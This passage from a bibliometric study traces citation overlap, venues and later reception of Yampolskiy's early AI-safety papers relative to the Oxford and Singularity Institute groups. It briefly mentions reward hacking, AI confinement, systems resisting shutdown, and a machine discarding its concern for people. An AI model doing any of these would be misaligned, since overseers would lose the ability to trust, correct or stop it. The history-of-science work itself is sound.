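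Yet when he discusses how a machine could recognise objects in its model of the world and whether it could compute its goals, he cites ten works on statistics, pattern recognition and machine learning, none of which is among Ring and Orseau's six references or in either of Yampolskiy's lists. A paper can therefore take its whole problem from another paper and still share few sources with it. Direct citations between corpus papers need to be counted separately, because coupling alone will miss some of the clearest cases of influence.

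### An institute paper

The chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, is a good choice to represent the institutes' own writing because it belongs, in a sense, to both. An earlier abstract with the same subtitle, by Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, has one author from each institute. "Thinking Inside the Box" would be a good second choice, though more of its references may come from philosophy journals. Comparing the two papers' reference lists would also help measure how closely institute papers resemble each other, which is necessary for testing the branch hypothesis.

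A quicker comparison uses only the works cited at the start of a paper, where authors introduce the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm cite 12 works in the opening sentences of their chapter on machine ethics, and five of these (42%) come from the institutes under the strict rule. The first paragraph of the Singularity Paradox paper cites 11 works, three of them from the institutes (27%). The first paragraph of the safety engineering paper cites 19, one of them from the institutes (5%).

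| Opening passages | Shared works | Jaccard index | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy with Muehlhauser and Helm | 3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Yampolskiy and Fox with Muehlhauser and Helm | 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Yampolskiy with Yampolskiy and Fox | 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The Singularity Paradox paper opens much like an institute paper. It has three references in common with Muehlhauser and Helm: Good's article on the intelligence explosion, Chalmers's article and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. They probably share a fourth, since Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 2003 work by Bostrom that seems to be the essay Yampolskiy cites in a 2006 printing. Counting it raises the figures to 0.21 and 0.35, about the same as for the complete lists of Yampolskiy's own two papers.

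This is not reliable evidence, though, because opening passages evidently vary a great deal even when the same person writes them. Yampolskiy's two openings cite only one work in common. His solo paper starts with predictions about superintelligence, and his paper with Fox starts with machine ethics. The paper without an institute co-author also has the more institute-like opening, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Yampolskiy had learned of the institute's reading through Fox.

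Searching the complete lists finds more of the 12 works. Six (50%) are in the Singularity Paradox list, or seven counting the Bostrom essay, and six are in the safety engineering list. These percentages are not comparable with the 37% overlap between Yampolskiy's complete lists, because people tend to cite the most widely cited works first.

### A machine ethics paper

Bello and Bringsjord's paper in *Topoi* is the obvious paper to compare with the safety engineering paper. If its coupling with an institute paper is much lower than the coupling between Yampolskiy's papers and that same paper, he had more in common with the institutes than his subject alone would suggest.

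A rougher comparison uses only Yampolskiy's own reference lists, checking how many of the institute and machine ethics works in the safety engineering paper he had already cited in the Singularity Paradox paper. The institute group excludes six works that were still forthcoming or came from talks in October 2011, since he could hardly have cited them earlier. He had already cited four of the remaining 12 institute works (33%) and two of the 21 machine ethics works (10%).

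The gap is in the direction the bridge and branch hypotheses predict, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 16% of the time. Yampolskiy and Fox chose the works in both groups, so the comparison can show which literature Yampolskiy was using first, but not how much an ordinary machine ethics paper shares with the institutes. Measuring that overlap requires complete reference lists from papers by other people, and without them the test of the bridge hypothesis set out earlier remains open.

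### What citation databases leave out

All these counts come from printed reference lists. Counts from a citation database could be quite different, because databases mainly cover journals, conference proceedings and books. They usually have no record for a web page, so they either drop a reference to one or keep it as unlinked text.

Six of the seven works by Yudkowsky alone in the Singularity Paradox paper are web pages. The seventh is the 2008 chapter. If a database dropped every reference printed with a web address, the effects would be as follows:

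- The list would shrink from 75 works to 49.
- Institute works would fall from 14 to seven by the strict rule, and their share from 19% to 14%.
- By the broad rule, the share would fall from 32% to 20%.
- Yudkowsky would go from the most cited author to two works, behind Gordon-Spears, Shulman, Waser and Yampolskiy with three each.

The real loss could be somewhat smaller, because a work printed with a web address doesn't always exist only online. One of the 26 such works is a special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. On the other hand, four of the seven surviving institute works are papers from conferences on computing and philosophy, and a database might lack those too.

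The safety engineering paper allows a harsher test, because the Singularity Institute's edition prints a DOI for most works that have one. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication, and many databases use DOIs to link references to the works they cite. The list gives a DOI for 37 of the 71 works from elsewhere (52%) but only one of the 18 institute works (6%). A study limited to the 38 entries with DOIs would put the institutes' share at 3% (1 of 38) instead of 20% (18 of 89).

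Missing DOIs also distort coupling. Only ten of the 28 works that Yampolskiy's two papers share have a DOI in this list, and none of those ten comes from the institutes. They include papers on Asimov's laws, robot ethics and machine pain. Judging by those ten alone, his papers would seem to share a basis in academic work on robots and philosophy and to take almost nothing from the Singularity Institute.

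Missing web pages therefore bias the result towards finding a separate strand, most of all for the organisation that published most of its work online. The bias is smaller for the Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff wrote for journals more often. Because of this difference, a database could also make the two institutes look less alike than they were.

Even when a reference survives, it can be hard to match. The Singularity Paradox paper credits a 2008 item called "Oracle AI" to Bostrom, but the web address belongs to a LessWrong post, "The Rhythm of Disagreement". If someone from the Singularity Institute wrote the post, correcting the entry would move one reference from Oxford to California without changing the total of 14. Another entry in the same list misspells Shulman as "Shuman" and "Ethics" as "Ehics", so an automatic search for either correct spelling would miss it.

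Dates cause more trouble than spelling. Four of the 28 shared works have different years in the two lists, or a year in one and "forthcoming" in the other. Good's article, for instance, is dated 1966 in one and 1965 in the other. A program that required the same year would find only 24 shared works, lowering the Jaccard index from 0.21 to 0.17. A program that compared only surnames would also make a false match, counting the "Bishop, 2006" in *Model-based Utility Functions* as the Bishop who wrote about computers and pain.

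For 20 to 40 papers, the remedy is to type out the lists by hand, correct each entry and record whether it is a journal article, a book, a conference paper or a web page. Publishing the counts with and without web pages would show how much of the result depends on them.

### Does a shared topic force shared references?

Anyone who writes about superintelligent machines will probably cite Good, Asimov and Kurzweil, so overlap between two papers' reference lists may show only that the papers have the same topic. If a large share of the references are to the institutes' publications, that may be only because the institutes had written much of the available literature.

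A simple calculation shows how serious this objection is. If two authors each chose their references at random from the same pool of *N* relevant works, the expected overlap would be:

expected shared works = (*A* × *B*) / *N*

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey has just over 300 references. If the relevant literature were about that size, lists of 75 and 89 works drawn from it at random would share about 22, not far below the 28 shared by two of Yampolskiy's own papers. With a pool of 1,000, they would share about seven. Authors don't choose references at random, and their preference for famous works would raise both figures. A high overlap therefore means little in a small literature, and nobody knows exactly how large the relevant pool was in 2011.

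One response is to give less weight to works that many papers cite. A common weight is log(*N* / *n*), where *N* is now the number of papers in the corpus and *n* is the number that cite the work. If 25 of 30 papers cite Good, his article gets a weight of log(30 / 25) = 0.18. A page that only two papers cite gets log(30 / 2) = 2.71, about 15 times as much. The rarer work gets more weight because two people who both cite an obscure page on the Singularity Institute's website are more likely to have a real connection than two people who both cite Asimov. But with so few papers, one unusual reference can dominate the result, so it is best to report both the weighted and unweighted figures.

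The machine ethics comparison group partly answers the objection. If corpus papers share clearly more references with institute papers than machine ethics papers do, a general interest in well-behaved machines can't explain the difference.

But most machine ethics papers are not about superintelligence, and a critic could reply that this narrower topic explains the rest of the difference. The commentaries on Chalmers's article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* come closer to holding the topic constant, because Dennett, Hanson, Hutter and Yampolskiy all responded to the same article, in the same journal and at about the same time. Hanson had a tie to one of the institutes, Yampolskiy probably had one to the other, and Hutter had no known tie. The topic would be a sufficient explanation if authors without ties cited the institutes as often as authors with ties did, but not if they cited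 Chalmers and then mostly cited work from their own fields. There are too few commentaries for a statistical test.

If the objection is right and nobody could write about superintelligence in 2011 without citing the institutes, then the institutes had already shaped the literature that any newcomer would find. An author might have come to the problem independently and found the institutes' work only while preparing the paper. That would explain the references without any earlier influence, but the paper would still lack largely distinct sources, which are part of what "separate strand" means.

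## Reading how cited work is used

About a fifth of the references in Yampolskiy's two papers come from the two institutes, but a count gives equal weight to a work that supplied an author's subject and one he mentioned in passing. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies of citation and concluded that only a small percentage of citations are influential. In *An annotation scheme for citation function*, Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar describe a 1975 study that classed 40% of the citations it examined as perfunctory.

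Scholars also disagree about why people cite. As Tahamtan and Bornmann explain, the sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists cite mainly to give credit. If so, Yampolskiy's references to Yudkowsky acknowledge work he drew on. Social constructivists think that scientists also cite to persuade, in which case we may learn more from a reference about the author's audience than about his sources. The opening sentence of *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* probably includes both kinds of citation. Yampolskiy cites a White House lecture by Stephen Hawking, which looks like an appeal to authority, but also a post from the Singularity Institute's blog, which would have impressed few computer scientists in 2011.

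Acquaintance also affects whom researchers cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 papers from conferences on language processing and found that researchers often cite people close to them in the co-authorship network, especially when they cite in support. An approving reference to the Singularity Institute by someone who had visited it may therefore partly reflect the visit.

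### Four codes and two coders

For the question of a separate strand, four codes are enough:

| Code | How the author uses the cited work |
|---|---|
| Problem | To argue that advanced AI would be dangerous, near or hard to control |
| Method or precedent | As a technique, or as an earlier attempt at the same task |
| Target | As an example of an approach the author rejects |
| Acknowledgement | In any other way, such as a neutral description or a place in a list |

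Published schemes for classifying citations are finer than the one used here. Teufel and colleagues used 12 categories, but five of them each contained fewer than 2% of the 548 citations they coded. Most of those categories would be nearly empty in a sample of only two papers.

Coders should treat each mention separately, because a paper can cite the same work for different purposes. Yampolskiy and Fox cite Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of AI systems three times. Twice they use it to explain why AI could be dangerous, since an AI would try to make itself more intelligent and would protect its goals from change. The third time, they treat the tendency to protect goals as helpful, because an AI with safe goals would help to preserve them.

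Teufel and colleagues told their annotators to rely on explicit wording and to ignore what they knew about the field or the authors. That rule is especially useful here, because anyone who has read about Yampolskiy's fellowship may see the Singularity Institute's influence where the text doesn't show it. Ideally, the coders would not know who wrote the cited works. Hiding the reference list is easy, but Yampolskiy introduces many people by name in the text, so someone would have to mask those passages too.

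Two people should code every mention without consulting each other. Cohen's kappa then measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) gives the usual formula, which in words is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose two coders read 100 mentions and agree on 79. Both use "problem" 30 times, "method or precedent" 20 times, "target" 10 times and "acknowledgement" 40 times. If they had assigned the codes at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "problem" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the mentions. Adding up all four codes gives:

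chance agreement = 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.40² = 0.30

kappa = (0.79 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.70

If both coders had called 85 mentions acknowledgements and used each of the other codes five times, chance agreement would be 0.73, and the same 79% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.22.

Three annotators using Teufel and colleagues' 12 categories reached a kappa of 0.72, though it probably helped that they had developed the scheme themselves. By the strictest convention in that field, agreement is stable at 0.8 and marginally stable at 0.69. A kappa of about 0.7 is therefore a reasonable aim, but estimating it precisely takes many mentions. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.81 with the invented figures above, and would run from 0.49 to 0.91 with 30 mentions. To collect enough mentions, the coders should read both papers in full and not only the passages that cite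 the institutes.

Annotators will probably disagree mostly about whether a mention does more than acknowledge the cited work. When Teufel and colleagues merged their categories into positive, negative and neutral, two annotators disagreed on 60 citations. In 59 of them, one annotator had chosen neutral, and in the remaining one, one had chosen positive and the other negative.

The codings below are a single reader's, so they have no kappa, and a second coder would certainly change some of them.

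### Where the problem comes from

In the first paragraph of the Singularity Paradox paper, Yampolskiy credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good. He cites only Yudkowsky and Bostrom for the claim that it could lead to human extinction, and he cites Chalmers for the view that the issue is extremely important. He then coins the name "Singularity Paradox" for a fear that "investigators concerned with the existential risks" already had, that superintelligent machines will lack common sense.

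Papers sometimes draw on earlier work without citing it. Yampolskiy illustrates the paradox with a machine that is told to make everyone happy and does so with drugs or forced surgery. He calls these "commonly cited examples" but gives no source.

However, only three of the 14 institute works in that paper's list supply the problem it addresses. Six describe proposed solutions or evidence about them, and he mentions the other five in passing. Even Omohundro's work on AI drives appears alongside proposals for making machines part of human society. A survey has to describe a lot of work neutrally, so a high share of acknowledgements is expected.

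Yampolskiy and Fox make much heavier use of the institutes' work. Of the 18 institute works they cite, 11 help explain why superintelligence would be dangerous or hard to make safe. They cite Bostrom for the claim that superintelligence could arrive within decades, and Yudkowsky for the argument that a machine pursuing a single human value would neglect all the others. They also cite Yudkowsky on Löb's theorem, a mathematical result that may prevent an AI from proving that it or its successors are safe. Two more works concern possible methods, and the remaining five are acknowledgements.

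The earlier count showed no sign that working with Fox had made Yampolskiy's references more dependent on the Singularity Institute. The way the papers use those references makes this less certain, because the institutes' share of the list stayed the same but the later paper's argument relies more on their work. Some of the change must come from the type of paper, since the later one argues for a position and the earlier one is a survey. Some probably comes from Fox, who is an author of three of the 11 works.

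Yampolskiy's survey contributes no technique. Its subject is the danger and what other people have proposed to do about it, so its citations about the danger are essential to it. Such citations are rarely essential in language processing, where researchers share most of their problems and the contribution is usually a technique. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, a study of that field, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) coded 98 citations as motivation and judged that 93% of these only positioned the citing paper among other work, whereas 98% of citations to methods and data in use were essential to understanding it.

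### Methods and precedents

Most of the methods come from elsewhere, although the two papers apply few of them. When discussing how to confine AI systems, Yampolskiy describes several related fields of computer security as well funded and easy to publish in, but cites no work from any of them. A reference count would therefore miss security research, even though it was his background.

Yampolskiy and Fox do cite work on biometrics, but it consists of three papers on artimetrics that Yampolskiy co-wrote. They suggest that artimetric techniques could develop into a way of dealing with more powerful AI, but they don't use any in the paper. They draw on medicine and biology for ideas about regulating research, comparing their proposed AI review boards with the boards that oversee medical experiments and citing the Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety rules for work on recombinant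 DNA. Neither precedent is connected to the two institutes.

The closest technical precedent is a small body of work on keeping software agents safe. In "The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked for a practical way to make autonomous agents obey Asimov's rule against harming people. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory responded. She later published as Gordon-Spears and as Spears, so a program could easily count her as three people.

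Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, describes the problem and her solution. The date is that of an online copy, and the article first appeared in 2000. An agent that learns can adapt to events its designers did not foresee, but learning may also break a rule it used to follow. Her method works as follows:

1. Write the agent's plan as a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them.
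2. State the constraint precisely, for example "Never delete a user's file".
3. Search every state the agent can reach to check that the constraint holds.
4. Repeat the check whenever the agent learns something that changes the plan, and repair the plan if the check fails.

Repeating the full search can be too slow for an agent in the field. Gordon proved that some kinds of learning never break certain classes of constraint, so they need no new check. For other kinds, she developed faster checks, one of them up to half a billion times faster than repeating the full search. She traces the idea of learning that preserves such properties to her own 1998 paper, "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers".

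This closely resembles Yampolskiy and Fox's "grand challenge" of finding a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of rounds of self-improvement. They want every generation of the system to produce a proof that it and its upgrades are safe. Weld and Etzioni's paper and Gordon's 1998 paper are also older than both institutes, so this idea had at least one origin outside them.

But Yampolskiy made little use of that work. Each of the two papers covers Gordon's research on agents in a single sentence, without explaining her method. Weld and Etzioni appear only in lists of writers on Asimov's laws, with no mention of the research that followed their appeal. Gordon's work therefore counts as a precedent, and a strict coder might classify Weld and Etzioni's work as an acknowledgement.

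Gordon checked constraints on what an agent does, but Yampolskiy and Fox say that their mechanism "cannot be a rule or constraint", because a superintelligent machine could probably get round one. They say the machine must have safe goals from the beginning. Their requirement for new proof after each change resembles Gordon's work, but their focus on preserving goals is much closer to Yudkowsky's. This combination fits the bridge hypothesis well.

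Taking a problem from one community and methods from another is also common when fields meet. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) examines papers that combine language processing with social science. These papers drew on other disciplines mainly for ideas and claims, and on their own for methods. In a hand-coded sample, direct use of a method or tool made up 21% of citations within the discipline and 13% of citations outside it. An author who combines fields in this way therefore doesn't necessarily represent either community.

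### The target

In their joint paper, Yampolskiy and Fox criticise machine ethics. They complain that most writers in the field only argue about which school of ethics to build into machines, and they cite Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish examples. They also reject the idea that intelligent machines should automatically have rights. Yet they use some works on machine ethics to support their own case. For instance, they cite one for the point that humans make moral mistakes even by their own standards, so a machine that imitated human judgement would not be good enough.

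A rigid coding rule can misclassify a citation. In their opening sentences, Yampolskiy and Fox list 11 names for the kind of research they are about to criticise, including "Friendly AI", with a reference to Yudkowsky. Read alone, the passage suggests that Yudkowsky is a target of the criticism, but they later adopt "Friendliness" as the property that safe machines must have.

Yampolskiy's two papers address different kinds of machine ethics. In the Singularity Paradox paper, he calls ethics for superintelligent machines "one of the most fruitful areas of research", and five of the seven works he cites for this come from the institutes. He therefore rejects the machine ethics published in ordinary academic journals but praises the institutes' version. This separates him more from the mainstream literature than from the Singularity Institute.

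Authors can also cite people with ties to the institutes in order to disagree with them. Yampolskiy and Fox quote Hanson on why people could live safely alongside law-abiding robots, reply that "this extrapolation is incorrect", and cite Fox and Shulman against him. Both references count towards the institutes' share under the broad rule used earlier, although Yampolskiy and Fox reject one and rely on the other. The sentence that rejects Hanson's view does not cite him. This is common in data that Teufel and colleagues report, where 69% of sentences that stated a contrast with other work did not contain the citation. Coders therefore need to read the surrounding text.

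### What the authors say about their sources

Yampolskiy and Fox suggest that advocacy by the two institutes may have brought the subject into mainstream AI publications. That describes how the topic became respectable, not where either author got his ideas, since an institute can make a subject publishable for people who were already worried about it. Yampolskiy's agreement to the sentence is better evidence than Fox's, because he had less reason to credit the institutes when sharing the credit weakens any claim to have started the field.

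Yampolskiy describes singularity research moving from forums and blogs into mainstream science, but he names no institute. He cites web pages by Hibbard, Anthony Berglas, Tim Freeman and J. Storrs Hall, among others, which shows that the online discussion was wider than the Singularity Institute. His account is good evidence that he took up an existing discussion, but weaker evidence that he took it from one organisation.

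His 2013 exchange with Muehlhauser seems to point the other way. There he gives several reasons for calling the steps towards Friendly AI "simply impossible":

- Human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can program them into a machine. Making them consistent would mean turning humanity into something else.
- Even with a fixed set of values, nobody could prove that a machine more intelligent than people would keep them as it modified itself.
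- A Friendly AI is more complex than other general AI and impossible to test in stages, so the unfriendly kind would probably come first.
- A very intelligent machine might treat its concern for people as a bias and remove it, as some people who grow up religious later give up their faith.

Muehlhauser answered the last point with his own example as a former Christian. He agreed that people change their deepest values, but said that a machine built as a rational agent would judge its actions by its goals and so would have no reason to call those goals irrational. He then granted that even such agents sometimes change their final goals, and Yampolskiy replied that they were in complete agreement. They still disagreed about whether the risk could be made small enough to run such a system anyway, particularly if somebody else was about to run a less safe one.

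So the disagreement was real, but it was recent and narrower than "simply impossible" suggests. In the Singularity Paradox paper, Yampolskiy had written that a fundamentally friendly system seemed "very likely to work if implemented correctly", although nobody knew how to build one. A year later, he and Fox made preserving friendly goals their grand challenge. Yampolskiy's ties to the institute had grown before he moved away from its solution, so his view in 2013 doesn't show that he was independent of the institute in 2011.

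Even his doubts had precedents. In 2011 he already cited Legg and Goertzel as people who had argued that Friendly AI was impossible.

### What "independent" should mean

People who call an author independent may mean that he had no ties to the institutes, that he got the problem from somewhere else, or that he disagreed with their solutions. An author can be independent in one of these ways and not in the others:

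| Work | Prior tie to the institutes | Did the problem come from them? | View of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1998 | Impossible, since neither existed | No | None |
| Yampolskiy, 2011 | Probably a visit | Largely | Promising, but nobody knows how |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 | Yes | Largely | The goal of the research |
| Yampolskiy's interview, 2013 | Yes | Largely | Impossible |

In deciding how much weight to give several people who share a worry, "independent" should mean that they identified the problem separately. A doctor who accepts a colleague's diagnosis but recommends a different treatment has given a second opinion only on the treatment. Similarly, Yampolskiy's rejection of Friendly AI is useful evidence about whether Friendly AI can work, but adds little to the case that superintelligence is dangerous. It does show that he was willing to disagree with the institute,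 which makes it less likely that he simply repeated its warning.

Social ties matter only because he could have learned of the problem through them. If he learned everything from the institute's website, he was not independent, even if he never visited.

Citations can't fully settle where he got the problem, because they show how an author presented an argument, not the order in which the author thought of its parts. Until earlier evidence turns up, the papers support the answer "largely from the institutes" better than the alternatives.

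By this standard, Weld, Etzioni and Gordon are clearly independent sources, but they support a narrower claim. Gordon warned that software that learns can stop following its rules, and her examples included planetary rovers, antivirus programs and telephone networks. Her warning supports the view that learning systems need checking after they change. She does not discuss the danger of extinction, so it would be a mistake to count her as an early source for it.

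## Following citations into mainstream venues

A separate strand would have its own readers as well as its own sources. Later citations are the usual evidence of who read a paper, but its audience also depends partly on where it appears. A journal or conference that looks ordinary can have an editor or host with ties to one of the institutes.

### Editors and hosts

| Venue | Work from the period | Editor | Special issue? | Editor's or host's tie to an institute |
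|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012 | *Leakproofing the singularity* | Uziel Awret (guest editor) | Yes, on Chalmers's article | None found |
| Thessaloniki proceedings | Yampolskiy's two conference papers | Vincent Müller | Conference volume | Müller was at Oxford by mid-2012 |
| *Topoi* | Yampolskiy and Fox | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| *Minds and Machines*, 2012 | "Thinking Inside the Box" | The journal's own editors | No | None found |
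| *Singularity Hypotheses*, 2012 | Chapters by Yudkowsky, by Muehlhauser and Salamon, and others | Eden, Moor, Søraker and Steinhart | Edited book | None found |
| *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014 | Yampolskiy on utility functions, and eight other papers | Vincent Müller | Yes, from an Oxford conference | Müller held a Future of Humanity Institute post, and the institute organised the conference |
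| *Physica Scripta*, 2015 | Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey | Not established | No sign of one | None found |

Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, organised the October 2011 conference where Yampolskiy spoke. Müller edited the proceedings and an issue of *Minds and Machines* containing invited papers from the conference, including Bostrom's article on the motives of superintelligent agents. Bostrom and Yampolskiy therefore contributed to the same event when Yampolskiy was just starting to publish on the subject, though this doesn't show that either influenced the other.

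Müller had started his post at Oxford by the summer of 2012. The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology's *CALL FOR PAPERS*, with a first deadline of 30 July, lists him, Armstrong and Bostrom as organisers of a December conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence. If he already held the post in October 2011, the editor who chose Yampolskiy's talks had a tie to the institute at the time. Otherwise, the tie may have begun only while the proceedings were being prepared.

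The December conference led to the 2014 special issue. The issue's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), says that the Future of Humanity Institute organised the conference, with Bostrom and Müller in charge of the academic side. The call for papers names only the programme as organiser, so a search for the institute's name would miss the connection. The PhilEvents conference listing, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, explains that the institute worked "through" this programme.

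PhilEvents also records that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted that year's main conference on artificial general intelligence, held in the same week. The proceedings included Hibbard's two papers of September 2012 and a paper by Orseau and Ring, who had no known earlier contact with either institute. Orseau and Ring had presented "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" at a conference 16 months before, so the later paper doesn't count against the independence of their 2011 work. The Singularity Institute was also involved, since presenters at both Oxford conferences were eligible for the prize it awarded to Hibbard.

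The special issue was not an in-house publication, however. The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. The journal published nine papers, including one by a keynote speaker. Two had authors employed at the Future of Humanity Institute. Three more were by Omohundro, Ben Goertzel and Yampolskiy, who had looser or earlier ties to the Singularity Institute. The other four were by authors with no known tie at the time, including a Hungarian language technology group that described its contribution in SZTAKI's *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013). Müller was not an uncritical advocate either, since in the editorial he asks whether rigorous work on the subject is possible yet and doubts that a superintelligence would necessarily have goals.

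The journal counts as a mainstream venue, but the special issue does not, because an institute organised the conference behind it. Coding issues is therefore better than coding journal titles. *Physica Scripta* does not count either, because it is a physics journal, not a computer science, AI or philosophy one. Its readers were unlikely to be looking for a survey of AI risk, so anyone who found the survey there had probably followed a link or a reference.

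Some of the institutes' ideas reached mainstream researchers without going through a journal. The website of the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, has Sandberg's slides, *What if we succeed*, which present the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky hypothesis" that most motives an AI might have would be unfriendly. A citation database would probably not record anyone who learned the idea from that talk.

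### Collecting the later citations

The procedure for later citations has six steps:

1. Choose a date, and look up every paper in OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar (an index run by the Allen Institute for AI) and Google Scholar on that date.
2. Collect the works that cite each paper. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar allow automatic downloads, but Google Scholar has no official way to do this, so someone has to copy its results.
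3. Merge duplicates, such as a preprint and the journal version of the same article.
4. Remove self-citations, meaning any citing work that shares an author with the cited paper.
5. Sort the rest by venue and by the authors' ties when they wrote, with a separate group for works by both insiders and outsiders.
6. Split the results into citations before 2015 and citations from 2015 onwards.

The split is at 2015 because, after *Superintelligence* and the open letter of January 2015, someone could cite an early paper simply because the subject had become prominent. Publication delays make the split imprecise. Sotala and Yampolskiy submitted their survey in April 2014, and it went online on 19 December with a 2015 copyright line, so a database could date its references to either 2014 or 2015.

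Self-citations matter a great deal for an author as productive as Yampolskiy. His 2022 paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* cites his survey with Sotala and his paper with Majot. It also cites a 2017 book as "Callaghan, V., et al." Yampolskiy was one of that book's editors, so a filter that checks only the printed names would miss this self-citation.

Databases can treat even a single reference differently. The 2015 research agenda discussed below cites *Leakproofing the singularity* without its title and gives the issue numbers, 1–2, in place of the page numbers, so indexes may differ in whether they match the entry to the right article. The survey appeared as a 2013 report and later as an article. Müller's editorial cites the report, and Yampolskiy's 2022 paper cites the article. A database that lists the two versions separately would show one of these citations for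 each, while a database that merges them would show two for the combined entry.

To measure the disagreement, one should report how many citing works each database finds and how many they share. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many works all of them missed:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database finds 60 citing works, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the databases found 80, so they probably missed about 20. The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make a work more likely to be in the other. It usually does, because both databases take records from the same publishers, so the true total is likely to be higher than 100.

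A small hand count shows which papers were cited in three early documents: Müller's editorial, the 2015 agenda and a widely read 2016 paper on machine learning. It can't replace database totals, and it doesn't measure how much the databases disagree.

| Paper | Editorial, 2014 | Agenda, 2015 | Machine learning paper, 2016 | Total by June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, "The Singularity" | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
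| Yampolskiy, *Utility function security* | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Yampolskiy, *Leakproofing the singularity* | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, survey | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Ring and Orseau, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Dewey, "Learning What to Value" | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Hibbard, *Model-based Utility Functions* | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yampolskiy's two Thessaloniki papers | No | No | No | 0 |
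| Yampolskiy and Fox, safety engineering | No | No | No | 0 |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box" | No | No | No | 0 |

Müller had to mention Yampolskiy's paper on utility functions because he was introducing the issue it appeared in, so only the 2016 citation gives much evidence of who read the paper.

The 2015 agenda cites two of the eleven papers introduced at the start of this report, and the 2016 paper cites three different ones. This is weak evidence of separate readerships, because two random selections of those sizes would have no papers in common about half the time.

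### The 2015 research agenda

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research that the open letter called for. *AI Magazine* published the article in 2015, and the 2016 date is that of an online copy. The letter gathered more than 8,000 signatures, so the agenda is a good place to look for the ideas that reached ordinary AI researchers. But it is not purely an outside view, because Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The sorting procedure would therefore place the article in the mixed group.

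Ten of the 85 numbered references (12%) have an author who held a post at one of the institutes. All ten are among the 35 references introduced in the part on long-term research, where they make up 29%. Adding three works by Hibbard and a talk by Omohundro at the 2007 Singularity Summit raises that share to 40%.

Russell and colleagues use the institutes' work to define many of the long-term problems. They cite MIRI on whether a self-modifying system can verify its successors, on how an agent should reason when it is part of its environment, and on systems that do not resist being shut down. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* five times by number and once by name. They also name MIRI as a group whose approach others could "extend or critique".

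Russell and colleagues cite Yampolskiy once, for his Louisville paper "Leakproofing the singularity", in a passage on confining AI systems. Two sentences later, they cite Bostrom on the same subject. They don't cite "Thinking Inside the Box", the Oxford group's article on a closely related topic.

They may have come across the paper through János Kramár, whom they thank in the acknowledgements for "major input" to the first draft. Kramár had co-written a 2010 paper with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, and he later wrote one with Yampolskiy. But Dewey or any of the conference participants who commented on the draft could also have suggested the reference.

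The short-term part draws on a different, older literature on safe agents. Russell and colleagues quote Weld and Etzioni to argue that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can make them safe, and they cite Diana Gordon's later work on agents that learn. The agenda therefore combines this research with the institutes' concern about superintelligence, but keeps the two mostly in separate parts.

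### The 2016 machine learning paper

A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recast the subject for researchers who build machine learning systems. They define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and describe five problems:

- An AI system may damage things its designers forgot to mention.
- It may find a way to score well without doing the task ("reward hacking").
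- People may not have time to check its work often enough.
- It may cause harm while trying out new actions.
- It may fail in conditions that differ from those of its training.

They illustrate all five with a cleaning robot, and argue that one need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively.

The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and none gives either institute as an affiliation. However, their acknowledgements thank Dewey and Toby Ord, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, and one of the six, Paul Christiano, had written a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers. The acknowledgements also thank Orseau.

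| References | 2015 agenda | 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85 | 170 |
| With an author from either institute | 10 (12%) | 14 (8%) |
| By Yampolskiy, alone or with others | 1 | 2 |
| By Orseau or Ring | 1 | 2 |
| By Hibbard | 3 | 1 |
| By Weld and Etzioni | 1 | 1 |

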